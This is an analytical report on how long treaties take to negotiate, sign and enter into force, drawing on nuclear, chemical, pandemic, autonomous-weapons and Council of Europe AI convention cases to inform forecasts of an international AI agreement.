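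Moser and Rose's sample has this problem, even though a Cox model can handle unfinished cases, because they drew it from a World Trade Organization database of agreements that governments had signed and reported. The sample ends in 2009, so talks that began in 2005 could enter only if they finished within about four years. Slow negotiations that began in the later years are missing, so the 28-month average is probably too low.

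A later study covers 157 trade negotiations between 1980 and 2016 in which at least one party was from the Indo-Pacific. It includes talks without a result, and counts those still open in 2016 as unfinished instead of dropping them. Negotiations went more smoothly for parliamentary systems than for presidential ones. Governments were also less likely to sign in election years, particularly in parliamentary and democratic countries. If the same pattern applied to AI, a forecaster would put slightly lower odds on a signature in an election year and slightly higher odds on the years around it. The effect is on timing, so a lull in an election year would not necessarily prevent an agreement.

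Even this collection covers only proposed trade agreements that led to talks. Guest looked hard for data on the share of proposed agreements that states eventually conclude, and was more than 90% confident that nobody had published a good dataset on this. Forecasters therefore have to estimate that share by judgment, and it can affect a forecast more than the average length of talks does.

If successful proposals take a mean of 2.9 years to reach agreement, at a constant hazard rate, then 1 − e^(−5/2.9), or 82%, of them do so within five years. The chance that a proposal leads to an agreement within five years is therefore 82% multiplied by the share of proposals that ever succeed. The table shows this chance for three invented shares, and for talks that take twice as long.

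| Share of proposals that ever succeed | Chance within five years if the mean is 2.9 years | Chance within five years if the mean is 5.8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 58% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% |
| 20% | 16% | 12% |

Doubling the length of successful talks lowers the top figure from 82% to 58%, while instead halving the share of talks that succeed lowers it to 41%. The published averages help a forecaster estimate how long successful talks last, but estimating the share that succeed requires looking at whether the governments concerned want an agreement.

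## Treaties reached quickly and slowly in the past

The time it takes to reach a treaty varies widely around the average. States adopted two conventions within five months of the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, but the treaty banning chemical weapons opened for signature nearly 78 years after armies first used them on a large scale. The table gives four dates for each of ten well-known agreements, which are not a representative sample. For treaties with many parties, the signature date is the day they opened for signature.

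| Agreement | Event or first proposal | Start of formal talks | Signature | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention (nuclear accidents) | Chernobyl accident, 26 April 1986 | 21 July 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 27 October 1986 |
| Assistance Convention (nuclear accidents) | Chernobyl accident, 26 April 1986 | 21 July 1986 | 26 September 1986 | 26 February 1987 |
| Montreal Protocol | Research linking CFC gases to ozone loss, June 1974 | December 1986 | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 |
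| SALT I Interim Agreement | US proposal for a missile freeze, January 1964 | November 1969 | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Irish proposal at the UN, October 1958 | August 1965 | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | US "Castle Bravo" test, March 1954 | October 1958 | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 |
| START | US proposal, May 1982 | June 1982 | 31 July 1991 | 5 December 1994 |
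| Chemical Weapons Convention | First large-scale use, April 1915 | March 1980 | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Indian call for a halt to testing, April 1954 | January 1994 | 24 September 1996 | Not in force |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | WHO declares Covid-19 a pandemic, March 2020 | February 2022 | Adopted 20 May 2025, not yet open for signature | Not in force |

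Some of the slowest treaties had fairly short formal talks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty each took a little under three years from the start of formal talks to signature, close to Simonelli's mean of 2.9 years. They look slow because of the years before the talks and after signature. Earlier attempts at a comprehensive test ban had failed before the 1994 talks began. The test ban treaty is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature, because 44 named states must ratify it and several of them, including the United States and China, have not.

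Even a treaty between two states can fail after signature. START II, the intended successor to START, never entered into force because the United States and Russia disagreed over it, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies for AI governance.

### Chernobyl: two conventions in five months

The reactor at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose the accident. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to convene government experts to draft two agreements, one obliging states to report accidents and the other organising emergency help. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and adopted both texts by consensus, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety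 and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's member states adopted the conventions on 26 September, 153 days after the explosion, and 50 countries signed them the same day.

The final clauses also saved time. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states, which could give it by signature alone, and took effect thirty days later. It entered into force on 27 October 1986, according to the IAEA's page on the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The assistance convention, which many states could not join without new legislation, took effect in February 1987.

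The Chernobyl accident made governments willing to accept binding duties that they had avoided for twenty years. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) recounts that the IAEA worked on a draft agreement on emergency assistance in the mid-1960s but gave it up as unattainable. Interest revived in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island, a US nuclear power station. Governments saw the value of a binding agreement but expected it to take too long, so they settled for guidelines that might later become the basis for one.

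Those guidelines made the four-week drafting session possible, because the experts were mostly turning existing advice into law. The agency had published one set on emergency assistance in January 1984 and another on reporting accidents in January 1985. The Soviet Union had helped draft the reporting guidelines, which became the basis of the notification convention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). Several European neighbours also had bilateral agreements on the subject, and the Nordic countries had signed one on mutual assistance in 1963.

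The negotiators also kept the obligations narrow. A state must report an accident only if radiation is likely to cross a border and matter for another country's safety. The convention does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five declared nuclear powers promised to report those voluntarily. Several governments wanted stricter duties, but the conference referred their proposals to the IAEA's board for later discussion. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today".

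The notification convention might not have changed much at Chernobyl. The head of the Soviet delegation said the delay occurred because his government had not grasped the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would leave the country. A government that made the same mistake under the convention would not have known that it was required to report the accident.

Governments agreed to a duty to share information within five months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, but took much longer over rules that would cost them more. They left binding safety standards for nuclear plants for later study that year, and did not adopt a safety convention until 1994. A convention on radioactive waste followed in 1997. Reform of the compensation rules lasted from 1988 to 2004. West European governments had estimated their economic losses from Chernobyl at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the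 Soviet Union had refused to consider paying.

### The Partial Test Ban: twelve days after five years

The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Public concern about fallout grew after Castle Bravo, a large American test in the Pacific in 1954. Formal talks between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened in October 1958. The three governments first sought a ban on all tests. The United States and Britain wanted inspections on Soviet territory to check for underground explosions, but the Soviet government refused.

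A narrower ban would have avoided this dispute, since states can detect each other's atmospheric tests from abroad. President Kennedy and Prime Minister Macmillan proposed one in September 1961, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The Soviet Union, which had just resumed atmospheric testing, rejected the proposal. In August 1962 the United States and Britain submitted two complete drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva, one for a comprehensive ban and one for a partial ban. According to the conference's records, the ENDC documents, the American delegate said his government would sign either.

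Two months later the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Talks resumed the next summer, and on 25 July 1963 negotiators in Moscow agreed on the partial ban after only twelve days. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* attributes the quick agreement to the decision to leave out underground tests, which removed the need for inspections. The three governments signed on 5 August, the US Senate approved the treaty on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October, less than a year after the crisis.

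The idea for the treaty and its text were both older than the crisis, but the crisis probably changed what the Soviet leadership was willing to accept. According to a contemporary assessment quoted in the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, also wanted to use the treaty to isolate China. The nuclear powers had also carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, which may have made a pause in atmospheric testing easier for their militaries to accept. We can't tell these causes apart from the order of events alone.

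The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty was reached quickly partly because it still allowed underground tests. The nuclear powers moved their tests underground, and a comprehensive ban did not open for signature until 33 years later. France and China did not sign the 1963 treaty, but it could take effect without them. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* puts the number of countries that eventually signed at 116. An agreement to limit frontier AI could likewise be narrowed to cover only what outsiders can observe, but it would still need both the United States and China.

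### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

Covid-19 did far more damage than Chernobyl or the Cuban missile crisis, yet no pandemic treaty is in force more than six years later. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic in March 2020, and its member states adopted a negotiating mandate 21 months later, in December 2021. The equivalent step took 25 days after Chernobyl. The mandate set a deadline of May 2024, but the assembly of member states did not adopt the agreement until 20 May 2025.

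It could do so only because negotiators left out the most disputed part. An annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) is meant to set out how countries share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens, and who receives the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies develop from them. Governments planned to finish it by May 2026, but they missed that date too and gave themselves up to another year, as Free Malaysia Today's *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026) reported.

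Many developing countries, especially in Africa, want a guarantee that they will receive the products if they share the data. European countries with large pharmaceutical industries object that compulsory sharing could discourage research. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes a "federated model" proposed by the African states. Countries or regions would keep control of the samples and data, and a manufacturer that wanted access would have to sign both an agreement with them and a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO.

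Negotiators had less to build on than in 1986. The WHO already had binding rules on reporting outbreaks and, since 2011, a non-binding system for exchanging influenza viruses and sharing the resulting vaccines, but nothing comparable for other pathogens. Covid-19 made governments want an agreement but intensified the dispute over its terms, because poorer countries had waited longer for vaccines and now wanted firm guarantees.

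Gaps in the agreement have made the annex harder to finish. Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations* (2026) points out that the agreement contains no firm commitments on sharing intellectual property and know-how, so governments are reopening those questions in the annex talks. The United States left the WHO in January 2026 and is making its own arrangements with some African countries. Those deals could allow data sharing outside the WHO system and give the countries involved less reason to compromise within it.

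Nine rounds of talks between July 2025 and mid-November 2026 ended without agreement. After the latest round, Tovar da Silva Nunes, the Brazilian ambassador co-chairing the talks, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). More rounds are due in January, February and March, and governments aim to finish before the WHO assembly in May 2027.

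The pace itself is now disputed. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that after the September round, some delegations saw no reason to rush given the stakes. This fits Fearon's argument that states hold out longer when they expect the terms to last. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, has urged negotiators to accept a workable system now and strengthen it later.

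Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is complete, and it then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chaired an independent panel on the pandemic, estimated in May 2026 that this could take two to three years. The agreement would then take effect in 2028 or 2029, eight or nine years after Covid-19 began.

Negotiators concluded both the test ban and the Pandemic Agreement by leaving out the hardest issue. The 1963 treaty worked without a ban on underground tests, but the Pandemic Agreement depends on its annex, so postponing the dispute over it left governments with an adopted text that they could not join. An AI agreement that left its compute threshold to a later annex could run into the same problem.

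### How far a shock speeds up a treaty

These cases suggest that a shock can persuade governments to sign something they have already worked out, but helps less with disputes over who pays or who gains. Other shocks led to no binding agreement. The Three Mile Island accident produced only guidelines, though it raised the same subject as in 1986 and involved many of the same governments. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Switzerland proposed a stricter version of the 1994 nuclear safety convention, but in 2015 the convention's members adopted only a non-binding declaration.

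Weapons have a similar record. Governments discussed proposals for international control of nuclear weapons within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, but the proposals failed. The shock for biological weapons came when defectors revealed that the Soviet Union had run a secret weapons programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, yet the convention still has no system of inspections. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected one proposed method of verification because it might expose companies' proprietary information.

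The Montreal Protocol, which limits gases that damage the ozone layer, is harder to classify. Researchers linked chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and aerosols, to ozone loss in 1974, and states asked for talks on a CFC protocol in March 1985. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that May, and the protocol opened for signature 28 months later. The discovery may have hurried the talks, which lasted only nine months, but it did not cause the decision to hold them. The first version of the protocol required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and states tightened it later.

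Countries agreed the Montreal Protocol just over two years after the report on the ozone hole and thirteen years after the 1974 research. Writers who want an example of a rapid response will naturally count from the report.

A larger bias comes from the way people choose their examples. Chernobyl appears in histories of treaty-making because conventions followed it, while crises that led to no treaty rarely appear. In an invented example, 5 of 50 crises lead to a treaty within two years, and 10 of 200 two-year periods without a crisis produce one. Someone who collects crises from the histories will find only the 5 that led to treaties and may conclude that crises reliably produce them. A crisis doubles the chance of a treaty in this example, from 5% to 10%, but 45 of the 50 crises still produce none within two years.

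A fairer test would choose crises by a rule that ignores whether a treaty followed. The three best-known accidents at nuclear power stations are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and only Chernobyl led quickly to a binding agreement. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, and they aren't independent, because the conventions that followed Chernobyl left less for governments to agree on after Fukushima.

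This evidence suggests that a serious AI accident would make a treaty only modestly more likely, and mostly one with narrow obligations. A duty to warn other governments about dangerous AI incidents would resemble the 1986 notification convention. A cap on training would resemble the safety and compensation rules that took years, because it would impose large and unequal costs. The fast agreements also built on drafts and guidelines that governments had already negotiated, whereas researchers and campaigners wrote the existing drafts for limits on frontier AI. If governments negotiated even a non-binding text before a crisis, they could probably act much faster afterwards.

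### Chemical and nuclear weapons compared with AI

Some writers use the slow history of arms control to argue that AI will leave governments too little time. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper released in December 2025 and revised in November 2026, compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions, including military value, ease of verification and the time available. Dasdan judges AI less favourable for international coordination on most of them. The ratings are his own qualitative assessments, which he does not present as measurements.

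Dasdan measures the time to a treaty from each weapon's first use. Armies began using chemical weapons on a large scale in 1915. The Geneva Protocol banned their use in 1925, but a comprehensive ban came only with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. For nuclear weapons, 23 years passed between their first use in 1945 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In both cases governments could learn from the weapons' use before they agreed on controls. Dasdan argues that for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, governments would need controls before anyone deployed the systems. He expects the period between credible evidence of danger and deployment to be shorter than the historical intervals.

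Dasdan says this is a conjecture. The historical intervals are observations, but the AI period has not ended, so nobody has been able to measure it. He mentions a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, which gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The previous year's survey had put that date thirteen years later. He acknowledges that neither the forecast nor its revision shows how much warning governments would have before a dangerous system was in use.

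The historical figures also measure how long governments took, which may be much longer than they needed. The decades between 1915 and 1993 include two world wars and long periods without serious talks. The Partial Test Ban and the agreements that followed Chernobyl show that governments can agree within months once they want the same text, although these agreements were far less ambitious than the controls Dasdan has in mind.

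A more serious problem is that the two intervals cover different stages. Dasdan counts from first use to treaty for the weapons, but from evidence of danger to first use for AI. The comparable period for nuclear weapons runs from the discovery of fission in December 1938 to August 1945. It lasted less than seven years, mostly during a world war and in secrecy, and states reached no agreement. States did act in advance on chemical weapons. In 1899 they signed a declaration at The Hague against projectiles that spread poisonous gas, and it was in force when the First World War began. In April 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders instead, which fell outside the declaration's wording but had the effect it was meant to prevent.

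## Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

States have tried to agree on limits to autonomous weapons before their use becomes common, as they did with poison gas in 1899. They have discussed possible rules under the CCW since 2014 but have not agreed to negotiate a treaty. On 21 November 2026, the convention's members met in Geneva and put off that decision for another two years.

### How the talks work

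The CCW is a framework convention with 128 members. Each of its protocols covers one type of weapon and binds only the states that join it. Since 1980 members have added two protocols on new subjects, or about one every 23 years. These cover blinding lasers (1995) and leftover explosives (2003). The laser protocol is a hopeful precedent because states banned the weapons before anyone used them, as noted in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November conference.

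Informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Members then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, whose mandate they have renewed several times. In December 2021 they told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which let them avoid deciding whether the instrument would be binding. They wanted the work done by the end of 2025 if possible (UN, 2025), but the group finished in September 2026.

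CCW members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block even a procedural decision. On the first day of the November conference, Russia held up the agenda in a dispute over whether observers such as the European Union could speak. The conference ended without adopting an agenda or rules of procedure.

The CCW group meets for ten days a year, in two one-week sessions about six months apart. The members' annual meeting in 2025, held in a shortened format, lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. But a lack of meeting days can't fully explain thirteen years of talks. The experts who drafted the two Chernobyl conventions in 1986 needed about 20 working days, which the CCW group gets every two years. Miettinen and Vanberg's work on unanimity suggests that the long gaps between sessions may matter more.

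### Why the General Assembly vote looked so different

On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in the General Assembly's disarmament committee for a resolution that called on CCW members to move to negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained. A year earlier, 156 states had backed a more cautious resolution that mentioned only "a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups.

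Mostly the same governments take part in both forums, and the main opponents hold the same position in each. A majority can outvote them in the General Assembly, but any one of them can block a decision in the CCW. The resolution is also easy to support. It creates no legal obligation, and because it refers only to "an instrument", a government that prefers voluntary guidelines can vote for it.

Fewer states express support when the commitment is more specific. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported that 130 countries had signalled support for a new treaty. Midway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Automated Decision Research's *Over 70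 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recorded that just over 70 had said by September that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, up from 42 a year earlier. These counts come largely from groups that want a treaty, and they don't all cover the same set of states.

None of them would have helped much to predict the outcome, because under a consensus rule the number of supporters matters less than whether any state is determined to object. Some states beyond the five that voted no are also reluctant. Turkey accepted the group's report in September on the understanding that it was not a step towards a binding instrument, according to an automatic UN transcript. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones, though it may have changed its position since.

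### The proposals for a new mandate

The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026, so the November conference had to decide what, if anything, would follow it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a new protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant conference committee, proposed taking two years. His draft would have set aside fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The United States proposed a five-year mandate for a non-binding text. The table compares these proposals with the mandate members adopted.

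| Mandate | What the group would produce | When it is due | Meeting days before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 |
| Committee chair | Draft protocol | 2028 | 30 |
| United States | First version of a non-binding instrument | End of 2029 | 30 |
| Adopted on 21 November | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 20 |

In a paper dated 4 November, the US government argued that states could update a non-binding instrument more easily than a treaty as technology and military practice changed, which made fast AI progress an argument against a treaty. It also argued that states could apply such an instrument without waiting for ratification, that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these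 weapons. Most governments at the conference disagreed, saying those laws were not written for machines that choose targets.

### What members adopted

Schialer's proposal had majority support early in the week, but its wording was weakened during the conference. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the last night. It appeared in a newsletter published by Lex International, which advocates a treaty. By Friday afternoon the draft included a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. Later versions replaced the protocol with an instrument that had both binding and non-binding parts. Under the text at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they had been removed by half past three.

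Nearly all the concessions Løvold described came from the majority. Fearon's model assumes that each side prefers either possible agreement to none, but Russia may not have minded if the conference had agreed on nothing and left the expert group without a mandate to continue. Supporters of a treaty wanted to avoid that.

Under the adopted decision, the group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that sets out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should put those rules into practice. The group will also consider whether the law needs further development. Its report, due at the members' annual meeting in 2028, is to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027.

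To "elaborate" an instrument here means to draft one. Members have committed to a drafting process with a reporting date, but not to negotiating a binding agreement, and 2028 is not a treaty deadline. The group works by consensus, so it may not produce a text at all.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also describes 2026 as his deadline for starting negotiations. States neither reached an agreement nor started negotiations. He leaves office at the end of the year, two months before the expert group next meets.

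### Progress or delay

Supporters of the compromise can cite a real change in the group's task. In 2021 members asked for possible measures, in 2023 for elements of an instrument, and now for the instrument itself. The new mandate explicitly leaves open the option of a protocol, so if the United States and Russia changed their minds, members could adopt a treaty in 2028 without agreeing on another mandate. Schialer also proposed the same reporting date. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward".

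The group also has an agreed text to build on. In September all its members, including the United States and Russia, accepted a set of elements for an instrument, and the conference endorsed them. Under the elements, states should keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command and limit the types of target, the area and the length of an operation. They should also be able to switch the weapons off where feasible, and responsibility for an attack can't pass to a machine. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the September report a floor rather than a ceiling. If attitudes changed, the elements could become the basis of a treaty, as the guidelines written before Chernobyl did.

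Critics reply that the agreed text avoids the main dispute. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) noted before the conference that its elements mostly restate general principles. They don't ban autonomous weapons that target people or those whose behaviour users can't predict, although the second ban had wide support. After the conference, the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

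The new mandate also provides fewer meeting days than any of the proposals in the table, and it uses the same verb, "elaborate", that members used in 2021. Most importantly, the group must reach consensus on the text and on its recommended legal form, and members would then need consensus again to adopt a protocol. A state that opposes binding rules therefore has several more chances to block them. Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years."

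Both sides are partly right. The talks have brought states closer to a finished text, but they have done much less to bring the United States and Russia closer to accepting a binding one. Those two countries' reluctance is now the main obstacle to a CCW protocol. After November, forecasters could reasonably raise the probability of a political commitment by 2028, but they should probably not raise the probability of a protocol by then.

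The record allows only a rough estimate. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for cases with few data, puts the chance of an event next year at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of years observed and *s* the number in which the event happened. Thirteen years without a negotiating mandate for a treaty give a 1/15 chance, or about 7%, of a mandate in 2027, and a 12.5% chance by the end of 2028. The rule treats every year alike and leaves out what is known about the governments involved. The scheduled decision on legal form is a reason for a higher 2028 estimate, but the stated positions of two states with a veto are a reason for a lower one. The estimate covers only the CCW, and supporters of a treaty could move to another forum.

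### The effect of battlefield use

In August 2026 the press reported civilian deaths in Ukraine linked to autonomous weapons. According to ABC News, activists say armies in a few conflicts have used drones that can strike targets independently, though not yet widely.

This seems to have made supporters of a treaty more impatient. At a forum in New York in September, Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, argued that effective rules were needed because the technology already exists and is spreading. The number of states ready to negotiate on the group's text rose by more than two-thirds in a year. However, the text also became more complete that year and the group's mandate was about to expire, so many of those states might have declared themselves ready anyway.

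There is little sign that battlefield use moved the opponents of binding rules in either direction. At the November conference Russia cited a paper it had submitted in 2024, which suggests that its position had not changed much. Russia and the United States already opposed binding rules, so their refusal in November doesn't show that battlefield use hardened their views. States may still find it harder to give up a weapon once their armies depend on it, and the early ban on blinding lasers fits that idea. Under a consensus rule, greater urgency among the states that already want a treaty makes little difference unless the states that don't want one feel it too.

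### Falling support for voluntary rules on military AI

Governments have also tried a less demanding approach. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which cover military AI in general and produce only political commitments. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (February 2026), a commentary from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, reported that support for the latest document was the lowest so far.

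| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 40 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Fewer than half of the 85 states that attended the 2026 summit had endorsed its document when RSIS published the figures. Fear of legal obligations can't explain the decline, because none of the three documents is binding. RSIS mentions a delay to the summit, during which momentum seems to have faded, and worsening relations between the United States and both China and Europe.

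The decline also makes it less certain that voluntary rules are an easy fallback if treaty talks fail. The United States argued for a non-binding instrument on autonomous weapons in November 2026, nine months after it chose not to endorse a non-binding document on military AI. The two positions may be consistent, since it may have disliked that document's content or the forum.

An expert commission set up through the REAIM process had recommended a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the 2026 summit document left out the recommendation. RSIS found the omission unsurprising. When the General Assembly voted in 2025 on a resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained.

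## The Council of Europe treaty, the UN process and the US-China talks

While CCW members were still discussing possible rules for autonomous weapons, the Council of Europe completed a general treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention took five years from the first preparatory committee to signature and is not yet in force. Governments have since launched other AI initiatives more quickly, including a US-China dialogue and a pledge launched in Paris, but these are all political commitments.

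### Five years from first committee to signature

In September 2019 the Council of Europe's ministers set up a committee to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain, but gave it no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The committee delivered its recommendations in December 2021, and a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence then took over the drafting and negotiation.

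| Stage | Date | Months since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers set up the preparatory committee | September 2019 | |
| Preparatory committee recommends elements of a treaty | December 2021 | 27 |
| Drafting committee first meets | April 2022 | 4 |
| Negotiators agree on the text | March 2024 | 23 |
| Ministers adopt the convention | May 2024 | 2 |
| Convention opens for signature | September 2024 | 4 |
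| First ratification, by the European Union | May 2026 | 20 |
| Entry into force | Not yet | |

The formal talks lasted 23 months, slightly less than the 28-month average that Moser and Rose found for regional trade agreements. If the committee's recommendations of December 2021 count as the first written proposal, the convention took 2.75 years to reach signature, close to Simonelli's mean of 2.9 years.

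Both measures leave out most of the preparation. The drafting committee first met 31 months into the 60-month process. A forecast made in September 2019 using an average negotiating time would have been about two years too early.

The speed of the talks is more surprising given how many governments took part. They included all 46 members of the Council of Europe, the European Union and eleven other states, among them the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, according to Data Phoenix's *the council of europe opened a first ever international legally binding ai*. In Moser and Rose's trade data, talks with more countries took longer. The convention was probably an exception partly because it requires little of governments that already protect human rights by law, and partly because negotiators let each government decide how to treat private companies.

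### What negotiators conceded

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It requires governments to make sure activities involving AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its duties apply in full to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf.

The main dispute was over whether the convention should cover private companies. The United States wanted it to cover them only where a government chose to extend it, while the European Union wanted them included. The compromise requires every party to address the risks from private AI, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations directly to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures" that fit the convention's purpose. Each party declares its choice when it signs or ratifies.

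By late October 2026 three parties had made such declarations, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Norway will apply the convention's obligations to private companies, while Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. The European Union will apply the obligations through its existing AI Act, so ratifying the convention required little new regulation of companies. The United States has not declared a choice.

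Other exceptions matter more for frontier AI. National defence is outside the convention's scope, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The convention also exempts research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a very large model and not be covered until it tested or released the model. Governments must assess whether particular uses of AI need to be banned, but they don't have to ban any.

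These terms helped bring in the United States, which signed under President Biden on the day the treaty opened for signature. China did not take part in the negotiations. Of the eleven non-member states that took part, six have not signed: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru.

The convention has no compute threshold, and nobody would monitor training under it, so even if the United States and China both ratified it, it would not be the agreement that people worried about frontier AI care most about. It shows that many governments can agree on binding text about AI in a normal length of time when the text leaves out military uses and most research.

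### When the convention might take effect

According to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026) and is the only party to have done so. The EU counts towards the five but is not a Council of Europe member, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, including at least three from members.

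As of late October, the Dutch database listed no other ratifications. Any later ones could not have brought the convention into force by early December because of the three-month wait.

JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) reports that Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the organisation's secretary general, hoped at the signing that ratifications would follow quickly. The first ratification took 20 months. The convention has now waited longer to take effect than KEI's median of 1.9 years. If it matched the mean of 3.4 years, it would take effect in about October 2027.

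That may be too early. Fifteen member states have signed, and none had ratified by late October. The times since each signed add up to about 24 years. When no ratifications have occurred, a rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate of ratification at three divided by the total years of waiting, which is 12.5% a year for each country. Even at that rate, three ratifications would take about 21 months on average. With the three-month wait, the convention would enter into force near the end of 2028, provided a fourth country had also ratified by then.

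The calculation is probably too pessimistic because it treats every year after signature alike. Governments rarely ratify in the first year, since they need time to prepare legislation. Seven of the fifteen are candidates to join the European Union, and the EU's own ratification gives them another reason to ratify. Entry into force in 2027 or 2028 seems plausible, but 2027 would require four governments to ratify soon.

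### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN's formal work on AI has moved faster, mainly because it has not required governments to accept new legal duties. In September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political commitment that called for a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. In a speech launching the dialogue a year later, Guterres (2025) described the compact as the first universal agreement on AI governance.

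The panel assesses evidence but does not negotiate. In June 2026 it warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through misuse, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance then held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The UN took about 21 months to get from the compact to this meeting, almost as long as the Council of Europe took to negotiate its convention.

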